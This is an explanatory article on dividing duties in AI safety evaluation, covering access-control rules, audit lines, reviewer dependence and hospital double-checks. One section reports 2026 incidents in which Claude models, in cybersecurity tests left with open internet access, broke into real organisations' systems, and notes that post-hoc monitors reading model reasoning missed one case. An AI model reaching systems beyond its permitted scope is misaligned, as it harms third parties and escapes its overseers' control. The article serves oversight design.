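# Staffing and separation of duties in AI safety review, evaluation and sign-off

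## The duties in a safety review and why they are divided

Separation of duties is the practice of dividing a task so that no one person can both do it and approve it. Banks apply it to payments, and IT departments apply it to system changes. In artificial intelligence, it applies to safety review, which means testing an advanced AI model, checking the tests, deciding whether its development or release may proceed, and monitoring it afterwards. These models are general-purpose systems, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, and they could do serious harm if they are more capable or less controllable than their developer believes. Much of what a developer knows about such problems comes from its own staff, whose employer wants to release the model.

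The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security. The law firm Latham & Watkins's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that independent experts prepared the voluntary code to help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to assess a model before it goes on the market and to keep monitoring it afterwards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must also define who is responsible for managing a model's systemic risks (the EU's term for large-scale harms), according to the compliance firm ISMS.online.

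### One model, from training to release

When a developer trains a new model, the safety review involves seven duties, and in a small company one person may hold several of them.

The first duty is building the model. The builders choose the data, run the training and save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. They hand over a checkpoint with a record of how they made it and its known flaws. The record must identify the exact checkpoint, because tests on an earlier one prove little about the one customers will get. For some tests, the builders must also supply a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. Otherwise the tests measure how often the model refuses instead of what it is able to do.

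Operators run the test environments, safeguards or monitoring from day to day. They install the checkpoint on computers that they have cut off from the company's other systems, give the evaluators access and keep a log of every run. The logs should go straight from the operators to the reviewers, so that the evaluators do not choose which runs the reviewers see. An operator who can both open the environment and edit its logs can use the model without leaving a trace, so these duties should be divided too. The security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, calls for different staff to administer access and audit functions.

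An evaluator designs or runs tests of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. One test might measure whether the model can break into a protected network, and another whether users can persuade it to bypass its safeguards. Before the first run, the evaluator writes down which results would count as alarming. Afterwards, the evaluator hands over those criteria, the scores, the transcripts (full records of what the model did) and a report with a conclusion, for instance that the model cannot carry out an attack unaided.

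The report goes to a reviewer, who checks the evaluators' methods and conclusions but had no part in producing them. Much of the reviewer's job is to judge whether the test would have detected the dangerous ability if the model had it. A score of zero may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that one of the tools in the test was broken. The reviewer therefore reads transcripts of failed attempts and reruns some of those attempts, then writes an opinion on which conclusions hold and what remains untested. A developer may add a second reviewer, who examines the same evidence and reaches a separate judgement.

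The approver is the person or body with authority to let training, internal use or release go ahead. The approver should receive the report and the review as written, not someone else's summary. The approver then issues the sign-off, a recorded decision that the model may move to the next stage, often with conditions. A model may need several sign-offs, since a company's staff can be using it long before customers do. Developers differ on whether an executive, a committee or the board decides.

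After release, operators monitor the model in use. Their alerts and incident reports go to the approver, who can restrict or withdraw the model, and to the evaluators, who learn what their tests missed. According to ISMS.online, under the EU code a developer writes a Safety and Security Model Report before the model goes on the market and then keeps it up to date, so the developer has to add findings from use to the report.

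The last duty is auditing. Internal auditors examine whether the other checks work, without retesting the model, and report to the board, not to management. Banks call internal audit the third of "three lines", behind the people who run the business and those who control its risks. An auditor might pull ten old sign-offs and find out whether a review existed on the date of each one, whether the reviewer had helped to write the tests, and whether anyone carried out the approver's conditions.

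### Missed errors and shaded results

This work is divided among different people because people miss their own errors and may slant results in which they have a stake. These two problems need different remedies, as two invented cases show.

An evaluator writes a test in which the model has to break into a practice server, and she limits each attempt to 30 steps. The task needs about 50, so the model fails every time, and she reports that it lacks the skill. Rereading the script does little to help her find the mistake, because she reads it as doing what she meant it to do. A colleague who has never seen the script asks within minutes why every attempt stops at step 30. He has the same manager and the same interest in an early release as she does, but he can still catch this mistake because he did not write the script.

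In the second case the script works. The model succeeds in 11 of 50 attempts, or 22 per cent, and the company has agreed to hold back any model that scores above 20 per cent. The evaluator decides that two of the successes were luck and excludes them, which lowers the rate to 9 of 48, just under 19 per cent. She discloses the exclusions in her report, and her colleague notices them. He lets them stand because they are arguable and because he too works for the head of product, who has promised the model to customers next month. Another reviewer from the same team would probably do the same, so the company needs one whose pay and prospects do not depend on the head of product.

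A separate reporting line would not have helped with the 30-step limit if the reviewer had received only the evaluator's summary.

An evaluator can bias a result without being dishonest. One who double-checks the alarming scores and accepts the reassuring ones will correct the errors that made the model look dangerous and leave in those that made it look safe, so the overall result will be wrong even though each correction is honest. An independent check must therefore be done by someone who did not do the work, has not been told the result, and does not answer to those who want it passed. The first two conditions mainly guard against error, and the third against the checker's stake in the outcome. A developer can easily meet the first two and believe it has met all three.

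### Four arrangements with two people in them

"A second person looks at it" can describe at least four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the people do | Example in a safety review | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | One does the work and another approves it, often weeks later | An evaluator reports and an approver decides on release | The approver relies on a report that nobody checked |
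| Two-person rule | Both are present for the whole operation, and either can object | Two operators together copy the model's files to another machine | Both give way to the same pressure |
| Maker-checker | One prepares an action, which takes effect only when another confirms it | An evaluator changes a pass mark and a colleague confirms the change | The checker confirms out of habit |
| Plain redundancy | Both do the same job separately and then compare | Two evaluators score the same transcripts | Both start from the same wrong assumption |

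The two-person rule has the strictest requirement for being present. Under NIST's definition of *two-person control*, at least two authorised people keep the material under continuous surveillance, and each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure, so a guard who doesn't understand the task does not count. In maker-checker, which banks use for payments, the checker can be in another building and confirm the payment an hour later.

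The names of these controls don't reliably show what they require. NIST's catalogue, which G5 Cyber Security reproduces in *NIST SP 800-53*, lists "two-person control" as another name for dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a command but not to be in the same room. Anyone judging a developer's "two-person" policy therefore has to find out what the two people do.

None of the four protects against pressure on both people at once. In *Two-Person Control* (2017), Pedersen, of the US weapons laboratory Sandia, describes the 1983 robbery of the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow. Two guards held the keys to the vault, and each knew part of the combination. An employee told the robbers who the two guards were. The robbers doused both with flammable liquid, and the guards opened a vault containing £26 million of gold. Having a second guard was a good defence against theft by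 the first, but it didn't help when the robbers threatened both. In an AI company the pressure is milder and usually comes from a release date, but it can also affect both the evaluator and the reviewer.

### From the counting house to the computer

Separation of duties began as a way to protect money. The City of Springfield's *Interesting facts about Internal Auditing* traces it to auditors whom kings and merchants employed to catch thieves before the 15th century, though that dating is loose. Pedersen likewise traces two-person control to the protection of financial assets, not to missile crews, as films suggest.

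The modern record is more reliable. *Internal control* (Hay, 1993) traces the concept through the accounting standards of four English-speaking countries. In 1936 the American Institute of Accountants defined "internal check and control" as the measures a company adopts to safeguard its cash and other assets and to check the clerical side of its bookkeeping. This definition already reflects both reasons for separating duties, which are to guard against dishonesty and to catch mistakes.

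Hay found that as companies grew and testing every transaction became too expensive, outside auditors came to examine these internal checks and rely on them where they were sound. Someone who assesses an AI model from outside is in much the same position, because they can seldom repeat months of testing and have to judge whether the people who did it were able to find problems and free to report them. Dividing clerks' duties does not, however, constrain the managers above them. The Treadway Commission, a US inquiry into fraudulent financial reporting, observed in 1987 that some frauds involved transactions under management's direct control, outside the system of checks altogether.

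Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1970s. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for secure systems, including "separation of privilege", whose relevance to computers they credited Roger Needham with seeing in 1973. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the firing of a nuclear weapon. They did not consider the principles absolute, and wrote that a design that departs from one deserves a careful second look, though the departure may turn out not to matter.

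David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the accountants' version into computing in 1987. Military computer security was mostly about keeping secrets, but they argued that a business has more to fear from someone altering its records, by fraud or by mistake. They proposed splitting a process into steps and giving the steps to different people. In a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods and a third authorises payment, so a false entry at one step won't match the next unless the people collude. They also argued that whoever writes or certifies a procedure should not run it on live data. That October, several professional and government bodies sponsored a three-day meeting about their paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy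 in Computer Information Systems*.

Such a rule can apply to each piece of work instead of each person. A clerk may prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, as long as she never issues a cheque for a voucher she prepared. A small evaluation team can work the same way, with each evaluator reviewing tests that a colleague wrote. This catches mistakes well but is weaker against shading, because each evaluator knows that the colleague whose work they are reviewing will review theirs next.

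### What separation costs

Each handover takes time. In its text on dual authorization, as copied by G5 Cyber Security, NIST cautions organisations to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals where safety calls for an immediate response. For an AI developer, this suggests that two people should have to agree before a model is released, but any operator on duty should be able to shut it off alone.

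Separating duties also requires enough staff. Hay records that when a speaker recommended reliance on internal control to New Zealand's accountants in 1950, some auditors there did not accept that it was feasible in the country's smaller businesses. The EU code lets small developers put less detail into their Model Reports, but this does not solve a shortage of reviewers.

It can also become unclear who is responsible for what when the evaluator counts on the reviewer to catch mistakes, the reviewer assumes that the evaluator was careful, and the approver relies on their two signatures. NIST's guidance on changes to computer systems, in the copy at myctrl.tools, makes both approvers accountable for the change. Because that doesn't show who checked what, it helps if each signature comes with a sentence saying what the signer checked. Latham & Watkins warn that the compliance and audit arrangements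 in the EU code may also conflict with a company's existing processes and its ideas of who is responsible for what.

The people with the least stake in a model are those furthest from its development, and they usually understand it least. This is the hardest drawback of dividing the duties to remove. Under the same NIST guidance, both approvers should have the skill to tell whether a change is correct, and organisations should consider rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation makes the skill requirement harder to meet, because it replaces someone who has learned where the tests tend to break with someone who has not. A developer can narrow this gap in knowledge by letting reviewers question the builders directly. The reviewers should read the transcripts first, though, so that they form their own view before hearing the builders' explanation.

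## Deciding which duties one person may not combine

Assigning every duty in a safety review to a different person would take more people than most safety teams have, and some combinations do little harm. To decide which combinations to restrict, a developer can list the duties and write down, for each pair, what one person holding both could let through, by mistake or because of a stake in the result. It then marks each pair as forbidden, allowed with a compensating control (a substitute safeguard, such as a later review of logs by someone else), or unrestricted. Finally, it sets up its computer systems so that nobody can perform both duties in a forbidden pair.

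A list of forbidden pairs does not determine how many people a case needs in total. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, recommend starting from a sensitive task, identifying the permissions needed to complete it, and then setting the smallest number of people who must cooperate. They use Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase, which has four steps once the invoice check is included. Because assigning a different person to each step may be too restrictive, a company might require at least three people across the four steps and forbid whoever places an order from authorising payment for it. The forbidden pair blocks the most obvious fraud, and the minimum number stops one person from taking on too many of the other steps.

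### Never both, or never on the same case

A company can forbid one person from combining two roles in two ways. Static separation means nobody may ever hold both roles, while dynamic separation lets a person hold both but not use them on the same case. The distinction comes from research on role-based access control, in which a computer system grants permissions to roles, such as "reviewer", and people get those permissions by being assigned to the roles.

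*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a static rule that bars a billing clerk from also being an accounts receivable clerk. A static rule can also cover a larger set of roles, such as by barring anyone from holding three of the four roles in purchasing. Static rules are easy to check, because an administrator only has to look at the list of who holds which role.

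Static rules are also rigid. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, considered static separation impractical because people in real organisations often have good reasons to act in both roles. They described a more flexible version in which the system records who did what to each item and blocks any step that would let one person complete the whole task on the same item. Some duties need such a record even when only one role is involved. Botha and Eloff, in *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments*, use the traditional example of a cheque that needs two signatures. Both signatories hold the same role, so the bank has to know who has already signed. A developer that wants two reviewers to sign one report needs the same kind of record.

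Software vendors may use "dynamic" in a weaker sense. In the proposed NIST standard, dynamic separation limits which roles a person can have active at the same time. Someone who is both a cashier and a cashier supervisor has to leave the cashier role, and so close the cash drawer, before acting as supervisor. Li and colleagues point out that a limit that applies only within a session doesn't enforce separation of duties, because a person can do the first step, log out, log in again under the other role and finish the task alone. A developer choosing such software should find out whether it applies the limit only within a session or across the whole case.

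Static separation can also fail when someone changes roles. Li and colleagues describe an employee, Bob, who orders goods, loses his permission to order and then gains permission to authorise payments. He never holds both permissions at once, yet he can now authorise payment for his own order. The same problem arises in a safety team when an evaluator writes a test in February, becomes a reviewer in March and then receives a report based on that test. Li and colleagues suggest either clearing the open cases before someone changes roles or keeping a history for those cases.

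### A table for a team of twelve

A hypothetical developer has twelve safety staff: five evaluators, two environment engineers, two reviewers, one approver and two monitoring operators. Internal auditors and the people who train the model are outside this team and do none of its work. The engineers design the safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and build the closed-off computer systems in which the tests run. The monitoring operators watch the model during tests and after release, and keep the logs.

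That makes seven duties, because verifying an environment is separate from building it. Verification is easy to leave off the list, since engineers check their work as they build and may feel they have already verified it.

| | Build environment | Verify environment | Design safeguards | Review | Approve | Monitor and keep logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluate** | Control | Control | Same case | Never | Never | Never |
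| **Build environment** | – | Same case | Free | Same case | Never | Never |
| **Verify environment** | – | – | Free | Control | Never | Same case |
| **Design safeguards** | – | – | – | Same case | Never | Control |
| **Review** | – | – | – | – | Never | Control |
| **Approve** | – | – | – | – | – | Never |

"Never" means one person may not hold both duties (static separation). "Same case" means one person may hold both duties but not perform both on the same case. "Control" means one person may do both if a compensating control is in place.

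**Evaluator and reviewer.** Letting the five evaluators review each other's tests would give the developer seven possible reviewers instead of two, but the evaluators would be judging colleagues who will soon judge them. A team of twelve is large enough to have two reviewers who write no tests, though they will gradually become less familiar with how tests go wrong. Moving people between the two posts every year or two would help, provided the system stops former evaluators from reviewing tests they wrote, even years later. Evaluators can also keep reading each other's scripts informally, as long as this doesn't count as the review.

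**Environment builder and environment verifier.** An engineer who overlooks a network connection when closing the others will probably also forget to test it, and he has evaluators waiting for him to finish. With two engineers, each can verify what the other has built, so a "same case" restriction is enough. If one of them is away, an evaluator can do the verification. She is likely to check the tools more carefully than the network, because a broken tool would spoil her test and an open network might not. To guard against this, she takes a fixed list of measurements and saves the results, which a reviewer reads before the first run.

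The environment verifier should not also be the monitoring operator who watches the run. Someone who has certified that an environment is closed will tend to explain away the first sign that it isn't.

**Safeguard designer and safeguard tester.** The person who designs a safeguard should not also test it, because he might test only for the attacks he already thought of. For example, a designer who builds a filter against five ways of disguising a dangerous request could test it with the same five and report that it works. A tester who has not seen the design might try a sixth. This separation has to apply to each safeguard rather than each model, because a developer carries its filters over from one model to the next. If it applied to each model, the designer could test his own filter as soon as a new model arrived.

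**Safeguard designer and monitoring operator.** The person who built a filter can often tell quickly why it raised an alarm and repair it. However, they may also be too ready to treat an awkward alert as a false alarm, so a reviewer should reread a sample of the alerts they dismissed. People who did not design the safeguard can also dismiss alerts that matter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's staff wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments.

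The approver may not have any other duties. She bases her decision on everyone else's work, and if she had done part of it, she would be judging her own work. Since there is only one approver, the rule keeps only one person from other work. Evaluators and engineers may not keep the logs, because they could then erase the record of their own work.

Under the rules in the table, at least four people are also needed to take one case from start to finish. One person could build the environment and run the tests, another could verify the environment and design the safeguards, a third could review the report and monitor the model, and the fourth would be the approver. Two of the four would then depend on compensating controls. The twelve-person team separates the posts further, so an ordinary case involves six people: an evaluator, both engineers, a reviewer, an operator and the approver.

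### Turning the table into access rights

A table in a policy document works only if everyone remembers it on a busy day. The developer can do better by creating one permission for each duty and giving each post only the permissions it needs. For the "never" pairs, the system blocks the assignment of both roles to one person. For the "same case" pairs, it has to check the case history. For example, it might allow a test run only after an account other than the builder's has recorded a verification of that exact configuration. Simon and Zurko note that some policies also require steps to happen in a set order. Similarly, the system should allow sign-off only after a reviewer has filed an opinion.

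Even when roles are assigned carefully, one person can end up with the privileges of two roles that are meant to be separate. Kuhn's *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* describes a case in which two roles exclude each other, but the privileges of the second are also available through two other roles that nobody thought to restrict. A person in the first role who also holds both of those can do everything the second role allows. In a safety team, an evaluator might be barred from the reviewer role but still belong to a "document editors" group that can change the text of a review and a "project tracking" group that can mark it as complete.

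Kuhn's safety condition therefore requires that no single person have access, by any route, to all the privileges a protected task requires. Li and colleagues add a mathematical reason to test this directly. No known method can efficiently prove, in every case, that a set of role rules enforces a separation policy, even when each rule only keeps two roles apart. But it is easy to check whether any one person already holds all the permissions for a task, by listing each person's permissions and comparing them with those the task requires. For twelve people, this takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet, and it should include permissions that people gained through old projects.

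Real systems usually have an administrator who can change anyone's access rights, including their own, which makes it hard to keep duties separate. Kuhn proves that if any two roles exclude each other, the system cannot also have a "root" role that contains every other role. The invented developer could give the administrator's job to its IT department, outside the twelve, and send the reviewers a record of every change in access rights.

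### The three lines model

The table shows which duties to keep apart, but not who is responsible if a model turns out to be dangerous. Many companies assign that responsibility with the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI company might use it.

In Schuett's version, the first line consists of the people who develop the AI and are responsible for its risks, from the leaders of individual research projects up to the executive in charge of research or products. The second line advises them, and monitors and challenges how they manage those risks. It would usually include the risk management and legal and compliance teams. The third line is internal audit. Schuett thinks the board needs internal audit's reports because the board's part-time members otherwise depend on what the executives tell them.

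The twelve-person team spans more than one line. Its evaluators, engineers and operators produce the evidence that the first line needs to manage its risks, while its reviewers do second-line work by challenging that evidence. An executive approver belongs to the first line because she is responsible for the decision and its consequences. A developer that labels the whole safety team its "second line" may therefore have nobody in a position to challenge the evaluations. Schuett also argues that companies should generally avoid giving second-line duties to existing technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely see managing risk as their responsibility.

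Critics of the model say that extra lines are bureaucratic and give a false sense of security. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya as saying that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The first line may take less care because it expects the second to find its mistakes, while the second may not realise that it sees only what the first chooses to show it. Reviewers can partly address the first problem by sending a faulty report back instead of correcting it, so that evaluators don't come to treat review as proofreading. They can also take the logs directly from the operators, so that they depend less on what the evaluators select.

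Another complaint is that people in different lines may end up doing much the same work. Schuett accepts that this wastes effort, but he argues that where a risk is catastrophic, a company should prefer too much coverage to a gap. This is reasonable for tests of the most dangerous abilities but harder to defend for routine tests, where a second full check takes reviewers away from tests where they are needed.

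There is little evidence to settle the argument. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better, but some of it measures only perceived reductions in risk, which are weak evidence of real ones. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units that had not been audited. The model is useful mainly for finding risks that nobody is responsible for, which a developer can do without adopting all of its terminology.

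### Testing the table on the incidents of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found the incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved test environments belonging to Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. Claude's instructions for each test described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew the connection was open.

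Irregular also said that internet access had been "unintentionally" available in tests that included unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, CyberScoop reported. The headline of Johnson (2026), *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, attributes the incidents to a human lapse. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

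These tests formally had more separation than the table requires. One company built the environment and another commissioned the test, whereas the table allows one person to do both with a compensating control. The separation did not help, because neither company had effectively verified the connection. Anthropic includes careful validation of every route to the internet among the checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The weakness was therefore in the first step of the procedure, listing the duties, and no rule about which pairs of duties one person may combine could have made up for it. A developer should write a name beside each duty for every test, including tests that a partner runs, and should not start the test until every duty has one.

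Appointing a verifier might not have been enough for Anthropic. If the verifier had only asked Irregular whether the environment was closed, Irregular would presumably have said yes, because it believed so. The verifier has to try to make a connection and record what happens.

Monitoring did not make up for the missing check. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally used automated review afterwards, and only on a sample of transcripts. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that the July review had missed. It had occurred in January 2026, also in an environment built by the same partner. The company discovered the overlooked transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of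 similar severity.

In its post of 31 August, Anthropic concluded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It said it had also needed explicit limits in the model's instructions, a process for verifying that an environment was closed, and monitoring that could intervene during a run. Its earlier effort to strengthen security across the company had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

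Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the partner must run each test in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and must verify this configuration before every evaluation. The partner should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to get out, under close human supervision and with no internet connection. The partner should confirm that the task is solvable, because a model that cannot reach its assigned target will often look for another way to finish. The instructions should state what the model may and may not touch, and should phrase each limit as an order, since a claim such as "you have no internet access" may be false. During the run, an automated monitor given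 these limits should stop the test and alert a person if the model crosses them. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally and has resumed outside cybersecurity tests on these terms.

The two companies seem to differ on how often a test needs internet access. Johnson reports Irregular's view that a full test of a model's cybersecurity skills requires it, while Anthropic treats it as an exception to agree on with the partner in advance. Because some tests need internet access, a verifier needs a written statement of which connections the test requires and should treat any others as faults.

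Anthropic's practices specify what to verify but not who should do it, so a partner could comply by having the engineer who built an environment also verify it. The table would forbid that. Having a second engineer at the partner verify it would be better, though they might share the builder's mistaken belief about how the network is set up. For a new environment, the developer could have one of its own engineers test the connections before the first run.

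Whoever monitors the run also needs to be independent of that belief. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the first three incidents. Those that block actions during a run caught this behaviour reliably, but those that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed one of the three, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

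## How much a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss one serious fault in ten, the pair will miss one in a hundred (10 per cent of 10 per cent), provided they are statistically independent. This means that the second reviewer is just as likely to catch a fault the first has missed as any other fault. Two people who work for the same company and read the same report rarely meet this condition. For example, if the report leaves out the transcript that would have revealed a fault, neither of them can find it, however careful they are.

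### Five levels of dependence

Nuclear engineers faced this problem when estimating how often human error would disable a plant's safety equipment. If one operator leaves a valve shut, a colleague is supposed to notice, but whatever hid the mistake from the operator may hide it from the colleague too. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) treated dependence as a continuum and picked five points on it, from zero to complete. For each point, they gave a formula for the chance that the second person fails when the first has failed. In the table, N is the share of all faults the second reviewer would miss working alone. The three columns on the right assume that each reviewer's own miss rate is 10 per cent.

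| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | That chance when N is 10% | Faults that both miss | Missed faults if the second reviewer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% | 10 times as many |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% | 6.9 times as many |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 4.4 times as many |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% | 1.8 times as many |
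| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | No change |

The formulas for low, moderate and high dependence blend the two extremes. Under low dependence, the second reviewer always repeats the first one's miss in one case out of 20 and misses at the usual rate, N, in the other 19. The share of cases with a certain repeat rises to one in seven under moderate dependence and one in two under high dependence.

A developer therefore can't judge from the number of reviewers alone how much protection it loses when one leaves. Ten times as many faults will get through if that reviewer was independent, but fewer than twice as many if the reviewer was highly dependent. In the second case, the developer may have been less safe than it thought even before the reviewer left.

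The formulas also show that a second reviewer's skill cannot make up for a lack of independence. If the developer replaces a highly dependent second reviewer with an equally dependent expert who would miss only 1 per cent of faults when working alone, the pair's miss rate falls only from 5.5 to about 5 per cent, because the expert still repeats half of the first reviewer's misses. Keeping the original reviewer and reducing dependence from high to low would cut the rate to 1.45 per cent. Adding a third reviewer, who depends on the second as heavily as the second does on the first, would cut it only to about 3 per cent.

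In a safety team, a second reviewer who reads the first one's opinion before opening the report probably belongs near the high end of the scale, while one who takes the raw logs, picks different transcripts and reruns different attempts is nearer the low end. These placements are judgements, as they are in nuclear plants. Swain and Guttmann thought their probabilities were good enough to compare the merits of different arrangements and to make rough comparisons between plants. A developer should likewise use the table to compare ways of organising a review, and should not use it to claim that a particular review misses 1.45 per cent of faults.

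### False holds and relaxed reviewers

A second reviewer also holds back more safe models. If either reviewer can hold a model back, each wrongly holds 5 per cent of safe models, and their mistakes are independent, the pair wrongly holds 9.75 per cent, nearly twice as many as one reviewer would. In 1,000 models, 50 of which have a serious fault, the second reviewer would catch about 4.5 faults that the first missed and wrongly hold about 45 more safe models, or ten needless delays for each extra fault caught. A developer might accept this if a hold means three more days of testing and the fault could help someone attack a hospital's computers, but not for a routine test of a minor update.

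The developer could avoid nearly all the false holds by holding a model only when both reviewers object. But a fault would then get through if either reviewer missed it, so two independent reviewers would let through 19 per cent of faults, almost twice as many as one reviewer alone.

Even when either reviewer can block, two reviewers may miss more faults than one working alone if each relaxes because the other is there. Suppose that each now misses 20 per cent of faults instead of 10, and that dependence is high. The second reviewer then misses (1 + 0.2)/2, or 60 per cent, of the faults that the first missed, so the pair misses 12 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for one careful reviewer working alone. Under high dependence, the pair does worse than one careful reviewer once each reviewer's miss rate passes about 17 per cent. If the reviewers are independent, that threshold is about 32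 per cent.

Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on how people use automated aids, describes an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a computer screen. In groups of three, they made more than twice as many errors as when working alone. But company can also improve performance. In a 1920 experiment, 93 per cent of participants did better at a word-association task when other people were present. The psychologist Robert Zajonc reconciled these findings by suggesting that the presence of others strengthens whatever a person is already inclined to do. If he was right, a reviewer who enjoys looking for faults may work harder beside a colleague, while one who is tired of reading reports may skim them.

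### Programs written apart that failed together

Software engineers have tried to make work independent by keeping people apart. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from the same specification without contact. The versions run side by side and the majority answer is used, so one of three versions can fail without changing the result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that the method has been used mainly in safety-critical systems because writing N versions costs about N times as much as writing one.

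In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from a common specification, and the experimenters ran a million automated tests on each. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. In a conclusion quoted by the software writer Jack Ganssle, Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level "for the particular problem" their programmers were given.

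Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that their critics had made inaccurate statements about it, and pointed out that they had examined one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. The experiment therefore shows that nobody should calculate the value of extra versions by multiplying failure rates, but it doesn't show that extra versions are useless.

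Reviewers who never meet can still make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. In an invented example, two reviewers work in different buildings and never speak. Nine-tenths of the faults are easy, and each reviewer misses 2 per cent of them. The remaining tenth are hard, and each reviewer misses 82 per cent of those. Each reviewer then misses 10 per cent of all faults, as before, but both miss the same fault in about 6.8 per cent of cases, nearly seven times the 1 per cent that simple multiplication gives. Almost all of the faults that both miss are hard ones. In a safety review, a hard fault might be an ability that the model shows only when someone phrases the request in an unusual way, which neither reviewer thinks of trying.

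A developer that measures a reviewer's miss rate on easy faults will therefore overestimate what a second reviewer adds. The same caution applies to language models. According to Shape of Code, people are again trying the method of writing many versions of a program because language models have made it easy.

### Two nurses and one medicine

Most of the direct evidence on human second checks comes from hospitals, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. In an independent double-check, each nurse checks the drug, dose and patient without hearing what the other found. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for instance by naming the drug, and the second nurse may then see what she expects and miss an error.

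In 2016, researchers in Sydney watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required two nurses to double-check 3,563 of those doses independently, and gave detailed instructions for doing so. The nurses followed them for 36 doses (1 per cent). They did a primed check for 92.5 per cent, and an incomplete check or none for the remaining 6.5 per cent. Nurses who believed they were following the policy had replaced the required check with a different one, and nobody could have told this from their signatures. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why nurses do or don't follow such rules, also warns that a documented check is not necessarily an independent one. It lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles.

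The double-checks that the Sydney hospital required made no detectable difference to the error rate. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they double-checked and 71 when they did not. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Independent checks were too rare for the researchers to tell whether that kind of check would have worked better.

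For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check, and they asked about a quarter of the time. The checked doses had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for the unchecked ones, although nearly all the checks were again primed. Nurses who ask may have a real doubt that their colleague takes seriously, or they may be more careful anyway. The researchers only observed what nurses chose to do, so they could not separate these explanations. Either way, a safety team has reason to let its reviewers call in a colleague whenever something worries them, not only when a rule requires it.

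Koyama and colleagues (2019) searched for every study that measured the effect of double-checking medicines or how often nurses complied. They found 13, but only three were of good quality. Of those three, one at a Finnish hospital linked double-checks to fewer errors, one found no significant difference, and one measured only compliance. None of the 13 examined harm to patients.

Researchers had difficulty counting errors. In one trial of about 129,000 doses on wards for elderly patients, nurses made 2.12 recorded errors per 1,000 doses when working in pairs and 2.98 when working alone. The researchers relied on nurses to report some kinds of error themselves, so they probably missed many. The Sydney observers, who watched nurses give the doses and counted a wide range of errors in different medicines, found errors hundreds of times as often. In a trial of insulin injections, nurses who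 double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched medical records for errors by nurses who did not double-check. Koyama and colleagues think this difference favoured double-checking. Even so, the benefit was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for some nurses having given many of the injections.

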